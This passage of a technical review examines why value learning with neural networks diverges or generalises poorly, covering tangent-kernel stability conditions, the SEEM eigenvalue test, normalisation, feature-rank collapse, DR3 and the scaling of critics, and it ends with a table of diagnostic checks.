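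If ε is small and κ₀ is large, the agent mostly takes the actions that supply its targets. The data are then nearly on-policy for the greedy policy, and a version of the on-policy inequality returns. If h(w) is the average update, then

w · h(w) ≤ −c₁‖w‖² + c₂‖w‖

for positive constants c₁ and c₂. When ‖w‖ exceeds c₂/c₁, the average update shortens w. Liu and colleagues turn this into a bound on E[‖w‖²] that consists of a decaying multiple of the initial ‖w‖² plus a constant. With a table, their method gives convergence to Q* itself.

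The inequality cannot hold in this form when there are more features than state–action pairs, because changing w in some directions then leaves every prediction unchanged. This is harmless, since training never moves w in those directions.

In an experiment on Baird's counterexample with ε = 0.1, κ₀ = 100 and γ = 0.99, the weights stayed bounded in all ten runs of 1,500 steps.

Bounded weights can still give poor predictions. In the one-state example with rewards 1 and −1, this exploration policy with the same ε and κ₀ replaces the endless switching with a stable point at w ≈ −0.008. The predictions there are about −0.008 and −0.015, which rank the two actions correctly but are far from the true values of 10 and 8. A general guarantee of accuracy would need stronger assumptions. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that finding the optimal policy is NP-hard even when Q* is exactly linear in the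 given features.

### Stability from averaging

Wang's *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (August 2026) took the opposite approach by changing the update so that T remains a contraction. The model has a coefficient θ(ℓ) for every point ℓ in a possibly infinite space. Two operations connect the coefficients to action values.

- Reconstruction computes each prediction as a weighted sum of coefficients, with non-negative weights that add up to at most 1.
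- Compression computes each coefficient as a weighted average of action values over the exploration data.

Neither operation can increase the largest error. Reconstructing, applying T and compressing again therefore shrinks the largest difference between two sets of coefficients by γ, and there is exactly one fixed point. If Q̂ is the result of compressing and reconstructing Q*, the predictions at the fixed point differ from Q* by at most

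max |Q* − Q̂| / (1 − γ).

Each transition moves the coefficients part of the way towards the target, with nearby coefficients moving most, whereas an ordinary Q-learning update can overshoot it. Wang proves that when the program learns from a single trajectory of n steps under a fixed exploration policy, the error in the coefficients falls like 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

In the one-state example, suppose the model predicts θ/2 and θ, which are the same functions as w and 2w. With rewards of 0, Wang's update converges for every mixture of the two actions. If the rewards are instead −4 and 1, the true values are 5 and 10, which θ = 10 represents exactly. But when both actions are explored equally, the update's fixed point is θ ≈ −2.7, and the predictions of −1.4 and −2.7 rank the actions in the wrong order. Compression averages the true values to 7.5, which reconstructs to 3.75 and 7.5,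 so Q̂ differs from Q* even though the model can represent Q*. Ordinary Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1 converges to the correct values when it starts from a positive w.

Wang also applies the method to the output layer of a frozen pretrained network, with one coefficient per neuron in the last hidden layer. The error bound depends on how many clearly different activation patterns those neurons have, so a very wide layer can need little data if many of its neurons respond alike. The network must still satisfy the weight condition for reconstruction, which the gradients of an ordinary network generally violate because they can be negative.

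## Testing the assumptions on trained networks

Researchers can compute the tangent kernel K of a real network on a sample of state–action pairs. The convergence proofs assume that K is positive definite and that it combines with the data to give a stable update. Most also assume that K stays close to its starting value. Researchers tested these conditions mainly between 2019 and 2023, on networks that are small by current standards. In 2025 and 2026, attention moved to the more practical problem that large value networks often train worse than small ones.

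### The kernel before training

The contraction condition of Achiam and colleagues limits the off-diagonal entries of K, which determine how an update at one state–action pair changes the predictions at others. In 2019 they measured these entries in untrained networks with one to four hidden layers of 32 to 256 neurons, using 1,000 pairs from each of three simulated robot tasks. For each pair, they divided the average size of the off-diagonal entries in its row by the diagonal entry.

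This ratio grew with depth but had no clear relation to width. ReLU networks usually had the largest ratios, while networks with sine activations had low ones. With 1,000 equally weighted pairs and γ = 0.99, the contraction condition requires a ratio below about 0.000005. In an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, the kernel entry for two inputs 60° apart is a third of the diagonal entry, so widening such a network can't bring it close to meeting the condition.

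Achiam and colleagues also built an algorithm, PreQN, to cancel the kernel's effect. For each minibatch it solves Kz = δ, where δ contains the TD errors, and updates the network with z in place of δ. To first order, every prediction in the batch then moves straight towards its target, as in tabular learning. A line search shortens any step for which this approximation fails. PreQN does not use a target network.

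PreQN's correction covers only the state-action pairs in the batch. The two-parameter chain, with γ = 0.9, predicts w for state 1 and 2w + u for state 2. PreQN converges on this chain as a tabular method would if every batch contains both states, but it diverges if each batch contains just one state, picked at random with equal probability. This is because an update at state 1 still moves the prediction for state 2 twice as far as the prediction for state 1.

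On five simulated robot tasks, with seven runs each, PreQN with sine activations was competitive with TD3 and SAC, two standard algorithms that use target networks. It did better on Ant and Swimmer and worse on Hopper. With ReLU it occasionally diverged, and lowering the learning rate fixed this but somewhat reduced performance. A better-behaved kernel did not always produce a better policy. Switching TD3 from ReLU to sine aligned its updates better with their targets but generally lowered its scores, although Achiam and colleagues did not retune it for the new activation.

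### Predicting divergence from an eigenvalue

Since Achiam and colleagues measured the kernel only at initialisation, they could not test whether it stays constant. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, followed it through training. They studied Q-learning on fixed datasets, without a target network. Let X contain the sampled pairs and X* each next state paired with its greedy action. If the greedy actions have stopped changing, the TD errors u obey

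du/dt = [γK(X*, X) − K(X, X)] u.

Yue and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue of the matrix in brackets the self-excite eigenvalue measure, or SEEM. Training diverges if any eigenvalue has a positive real part. This test is the same as the earlier one on the stability matrix, with the sign reversed, when the data cover every next pair equally often, but it also works when next pairs are missing. For the two-parameter chain with equal sampling, the matrix is [[0.8, 2.5], [−0.2, −0.5]]. Its eigenvalues have real part 0.15, so the test correctly predicts divergence.

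The experiments used three-layer networks on D4RL, a collection of recorded data from simulated robots. Raising γ raised SEEM, and the runs with positive SEEM were the ones whose predictions eventually passed a million. Within a run, predictions stayed stable until SEEM rose to a large positive value.

The kernel did not stay constant, as step 3 of the supervised proof requires. What settled was its direction, meaning the size of its entries relative to one another. In a ReLU network with L layers, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the predictions by about cᴸ and the kernel by about c²ᴸ⁻². As a diverging network's weights grow, its kernel grows too and speeds up the divergence. With a constant kernel the errors would grow exponentially. Here, under plain gradient descent, they reach infinity in finite time:

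‖u‖ ∝ (1 − ct)^(−L/(2L−2)), for some constant c > 0.

For two layers, 1/‖u‖ therefore falls linearly. Yue and colleagues fitted a line to steps 450 to 500 of one run, which predicted a collapse at step 605, and training did break down there. In theory, weights grow linearly under the Adam optimiser, and a three-layer network's predictions grow like t³. The experiments matched this as well.

These results support the linear stability analysis outside the regime for which theorists proved it. But Yue and colleagues assume that the kernel's direction and the greedy actions settle. They base this assumption on observation and could not explain why it happens. Their analysis also leaves out target networks and data collected during training.

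### Why normalisation helps

Yue and colleagues traced the positive eigenvalues to extrapolation. Far from the data, a ReLU network is close to a linear function, so its gradients grow with the size of the input. In a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden neurons, an update at the input (0.1, 0.2) changed the prediction at (4, 4) about 4.5 times as much as it changed the prediction at the updated point. The greedy action is often extreme, so these distant predictions end up in the targets.

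Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations for each input separately, so that they have mean 0 and variance 1. With layer normalisation, the kernel was largest at the updated point and fell with distance.

A simple case shows part of the reason. Suppose the last hidden layer gives every input a feature vector of the same length, and training changes only the output weights. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives K(x*, x) ≤ K(x, x), so updating on a single transition can't move the target further than the prediction. On the two-state chain, TD learning converges for every mixture of updates that includes both states if the two states' feature vectors have equal length and are linearly independent.

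Equal feature lengths don't guarantee convergence in general. In Sutton and Barto's version of Baird's counterexample, all seven feature vectors have length √5, and TD learning still diverges. Yue and colleagues note that normalisation shrinks an upper bound on SEEM, but this bound is never negative, so their argument doesn't establish convergence.

The experiments are more convincing. On recorded data from the Walker2d task, layer normalisation kept SEEM low and the predictions stable. Weight normalisation helped somewhat, while dropout and weight decay did not. Yue and colleagues also kept a random 1% of the transitions in nine datasets. Adding layer normalisation then raised the total score of CQL, an algorithm that penalises high values for unfamiliar actions, from 50 to 300. Layer normalisation made little difference with the full data. This fits the theory of gaps in the data, because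 a complete trajectory contains the transitions that correct each bootstrapped value, and random sampling removes most of them.

Later studies of algorithms that train a policy network, the actor, alongside a value network, the critic, suggest that normalisation matters but is not always enough. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that a critic without normalisation failed almost entirely on a peg-insertion task at all four settings tried. Layer normalisation and hyperspherical normalisation, which fixes the length of vectors, both worked about equally well. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) found that normalising the critics paired with very small actors reduced the underestimation of values but did little for performance.

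### Feature rank

A value network can also fail by losing the ability to fit its targets. Let Φ be the last hidden layer's feature matrix for a batch of inputs. The output weights contribute ΦΦᵀ to the kernel, so if Φ has low rank, that term is singular and step 2 depends on the other layers.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effective rank of Φ, which is the smallest number of singular values that add up to at least 99% of the total. On Atari games with fixed data, the effective rank fell to between 20 and 100 for networks with 512 features, and scores usually fell too. The researchers varied the training to find out why the rank fell.

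| Training | Did the rank collapse? |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | yes |
| Q-learning with four times the data | yes |
| Q-learning, new network each round | yes |
| Bootstrapped evaluation of a fixed policy | yes |
| Regression on observed returns | no |
| Regression on the optimal values (grid world) | no |

The last two rows, the supervised controls, suggest that bootstrapping is the cause. A penalty that evened out the singular values improved DQN on all 16 Atari games tested with fixed data, by a median of 74.5%, but it lowered DQN's median score by 11.5% when new data arrived during training. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the penalty treats a symptom.

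Their theoretical explanation is weaker than the controls. They model each round as kernel regression, so that after k rounds the values are a matrix AM_k times the rewards, where M_k = I + S + … + Sᵏ⁻¹, S = γPA and A describes how closely each regression fits its labels. They prove that the effective rank of M_k tends to fall and infer that the model becomes unable to represent the true values. But the effective rank also falls in exact tabular value iteration, where A = I. For example, if P has eigenvalues 1 and 0 and γ = 0.99, the singular values of M_k start at 1 and 1 and approach 100 and 1, so the effective rank falls from 2 to 1 even though the values converge to the right answer.

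The link between rank and performance also depended on the setup. In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) found a correlation on Atari when they varied only a few settings of one algorithm, but it disappeared when they included more models and settings. Across 256 configurations on two games, rank and score were strongly correlated for ReLU networks but not for tanh networks.

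Gulcehre and colleagues traced much of the collapse in ReLU networks to dead units, neurons that output 0 for every input. If a layer has D neurons and k of them are dead, its rank is at most D − k. High learning rates produced many dead units and a rank collapse even in behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions by supervised learning and does not bootstrap. Bootstrapping made the problem worse by causing collapses at lower learning rates.

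Two comparisons count against rank as the main explanation. DQN scored higher than behaviour cloning despite having a much lower rank. Gulcehre and colleagues also froze a partly trained agent and continued training a copy on data the frozen agent generated. Regression on observed returns raised the copy's rank, but its performance still dropped. A very low rank in a ReLU network is still a useful warning sign, but a high rank does not show that the network has learned accurate values.

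### What gradient noise selects

Step 4 of the supervised proof, which identifies the perfect fit that training reaches, assumes a nearly constant kernel. In a network whose kernel changes, noise in the gradients can keep moving the parameters along the surface of perfect fits. In regression with noisy labels, this drift tends towards parameters where Σ K(x, x), the sum of squared gradient lengths, is small, and such solutions often generalise well.

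*DR3* derives the corresponding preference for TD learning. Under a simplifying assumption about the noise, the drift favours settings with a low value of

Σ [K(x, x) − γK(x, x′)],

where x′ is the next state–action pair and the calculation treats its gradient as a constant. The first term is the one from regression. The second rewards a large K(x, x′), which means that updating a prediction also moves its own target.

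This sum is minus the trace of Yue and colleagues' matrix. The matrix's eigenvalues add up to its trace, so lowering the sum raises their total and pushes training towards instability. If the sum is zero or negative, at least one eigenvalue has a real part of zero or more, and *DR3* shows that TD learning with fixed features does not converge. On the two-parameter chain, the sum is 6 − 0.9 × 7 = −0.3. A zero or negative sum is sufficient for non-convergence but not necessary, since Baird's example diverges with a positive sum.

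If every next pair also appears in the data as a starting pair, large gradients at x′ are also penalised, and the harmful preference largely disappears. The experiments, which used 1% of the recorded data from two Atari games, are consistent with this. The inner product of the features at consecutive pairs stayed low in regression on observed returns and in offline SARSA, which bootstraps from the next action in the recording. It kept rising when the next action came from a model of the recorded policy or from maximising Q, even while the average prediction was stable. This narrows Kumar and colleagues' conclusion, since here bootstrapping did harm only when the targets used actions that the data did not contain.

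The proposed fix, also called DR3, adds the inner products φ(x) · φ(x′) to the loss as a penalty. The table shows normalised scores on 17 Atari games, averaged over training, for CQL and for REM, which trains on random mixtures of several value estimates.

| Share of data | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, random | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| 5%, random | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
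| 10%, earliest | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

The penalty also prevented most of the rank collapse. These gains support the diagnosis, but they don't establish that gradient noise causes the coupling between a prediction and its target, because penalising that coupling should help regardless of its cause. Yue and colleagues object that the derivation assumes a TD error near zero, which is rare in practice. They also found that DR3 made no substantial difference to Diff-QL, another algorithm for fixed data.

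### Interference between states

The off-diagonal entries of K also allow a network to generalise. In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) call these entries interference and compare their role in TD and supervised learning. Their main task used ordinary image datasets. A classifier saw the whole image, while an agent with the same architecture started with an 8 × 8 window in the centre and could either move the window to reveal more or guess the class.

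In classification, networks with more interference had a larger gap between training and test performance, with a correlation above 0.9. In TD learning with enough training images, the relation reversed, and the networks with little interference generalised worst. Bengio and colleagues interpret this as memorisation. But when they pooled all the dataset sizes, the two ordinary regression tasks they used as a control behaved more like TD learning than like classification, so part of the difference between TD learning and classification may come from predicting numbers instead of classes.

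Their Atari experiment is more closely controlled. They trained networks on an expert's recorded play in three games and measured how much an update at one moment reduced the TD loss up to 30 steps before and after it. The labels were r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with Q taken from the fixed expert network in one version and from the network being trained in the other. The loss reduction at neighbouring moments was less than a tenth as large when Q came from the network being trained. The loss change depends on the size of the errors as well as on the kernel, so this result alone does not show that the kernel entries shrank. They also measured the angle between gradients, which does not depend on the errors. Gradients at neighbouring moments became more similar as the targets relied less on bootstrapping.

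*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation that starts with values stored in a table, one entry per state. Suppose part of the error is an eigenvector of the transition matrix P with eigenvalue λ. Regression on the true values removes every such part at the same rate, while TD learning removes it at rate 1 − γλ. At γ = 0.9, an error that is the same in every state (λ = 1) decays at rate 0.1. An error of the same size that changes sign at every step (λ = −1) decays at rate 1.9 and contributes 361 times as much to the squared TD error. TD learning therefore fits abrupt differences between successive states first, and a network may learn features that separate those states.

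In a supervised control experiment, networks first learned rapidly varying targets and were then fine-tuned on a value function. They interpolated badly between the training states, which suggests that the order of learning can lastingly impair interpolation even without bootstrapping. On tasks with frequent rewards, agents' networks trained by TD learning generalised less between states than untrained networks. Training a new network to copy the finished policy by supervised learning improved performance on unseen game levels.

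Weak interference makes a network behave more like a lookup table, which helps stability, so the same property can make training converge and the result generalise poorly. This can be consistent with the rising inner products in *DR3*, because those rose for next actions missing from the data. Inner products also grow with the length of the feature vectors, which the angle between gradients does not measure. A network could separate the states it trains on and still couple their values to those of unseen actions.

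### Do larger networks train more stably?

In 2018, van Hasselt and colleagues found that larger networks more often predicted impossible values on Atari, the opposite of what the near-initialisation theorems suggest for wider networks. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still found the problem at much larger sizes, in critics trained for simulated walking robots. At the default size, layer normalisation was the most important part of the architecture. At 33 million and 139 million parameters, most densely connected critics got much worse, and those without residual connections, which let a layer's input bypass it, collapsed.

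These failures show that adding parameters is not enough to make value learning stable in practice. They do not refute the theorems, which apply to networks whose output is scaled down as they widen and whose weights stay near their starting values. Ordinary networks have neither property. Achiam and colleagues found that the diagonal entries of K tend to increase with width, so a step size that suits a small network can overshoot in a large one.

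Since 2018, researchers have found several ways to make larger critics work. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists some of them. SimBa uses a residual architecture biased towards simple functions, BRO combines strong weight regularisation with more updates per transition, and other methods limit the size of the weight matrices or remove connections at random before training. In the 2025 scaling study, the best results came from dynamic sparse training, which uses only some of the connections at a time and changes which ones during training. Most of these methods restrict the network in some way, so their success is not evidence for the unrestricted wide networks in the theory. They also change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which condition of the proof they restore.

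*A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead normalises the size of the values. It computes the scale of the predictions in each batch and divides the critic's update by that scale, which leaves the solution of the Bellman equation unchanged. In its experiments the values stopped growing. The paper attributes this to a restored contraction, but that can't be the reason for a fixed policy and a constant kernel, because dividing an update by a positive number does not change the sign of any eigenvalue. If the divisor grows in proportion to the error, exponential growth becomes linear, which is still unbounded. The benefit may instead come from the critic's interaction with the actors, which learn from the same values.

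### Training without a target network

In theory, freezing the target can stabilise an overparametrised model that otherwise diverges. Normalisation sometimes makes this unnecessary. When Yue and colleagues removed the slowly updated target network from SAC on two robot tasks, its scores stayed near zero. When they added layer normalisation, SAC performed as well without the target network as standard SAC did with it.

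CrossQ, which grew out of a 2019 method called CrossNorm, also has no target network. It uses batch normalisation, which rescales activations with averages over a batch. Batch normalisation can cause problems in value learning because the current and next actions have different distributions. Yue and colleagues suspect that this mismatch caused the oscillations they saw with batch normalisation. CrossQ passes the current and next state-action pairs through the network as one batch, so they share the same averages. PQN, published in 2025, uses neither a target network nor a store of past experience. It relies on layer normalisation and fresh data from many parallel copies of the environment.

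These methods show that a frozen target is not necessary for good performance. Normalisation alone may not be enough to replace it, because PQN also trains on fresh data, which reduces the mismatch between the policy and its data, another part of the deadly triad.

### Classification instead of squared error

Some recent critics divide the range of values into bins and output a probability for each bin. The prediction is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities. The label is also a distribution over bins, built from the reward and the network's prediction for the next state. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the label and the output probabilities, as in classification.

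Cross-entropy limits the damage that one bad target can do. Under a squared error, a TD error of 1,000 gives an update 1,000 times as large as a TD error of 1. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to each logit is a difference of two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. The prediction also can't leave the range of the bins, so if they run from −100 to 100, the impossible values that van Hasselt and colleagues counted can't occur.

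For a frozen label, a positive definite kernel still makes the loss fall, so step 2 still holds. With bootstrapping, the label still moves, and a bounded prediction can be wrong or keep oscillating. The linear equation for the errors no longer holds, so the eigenvalue test applies only close to a fixed point. The evidence from large critics does not isolate the effect of the loss. For example, *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that combines critics that predict distributions with hyperspherical normalisation.

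### What to measure

A few hundred transitions are enough for most of these checks. The kernel checks should include the next actions that the targets use, even if those actions are missing from the data.

| Check | Warning sign | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue of K(X, X) | close to zero | some errors hardly shrink, even with fixed labels |
| K now against K at the start | large change in size or direction | near-initialisation theorems do not apply |
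| Eigenvalues of γK(X*, X) − K(X, X) | a positive real part | updates push targets away faster than predictions can follow |
| Same network trained on observed returns | trains well, while TD learning fails | the problem lies in bootstrapping, not in the network's capacity |
| Dead units and effective rank | many dead units, very low rank | the network is losing capacity to fit new targets |
| Predictions against returns from new episodes | large gap despite a low TD error | training converged to wrong values |
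| Same run at twice the width | more extreme predictions | the step size or architecture does not scale |
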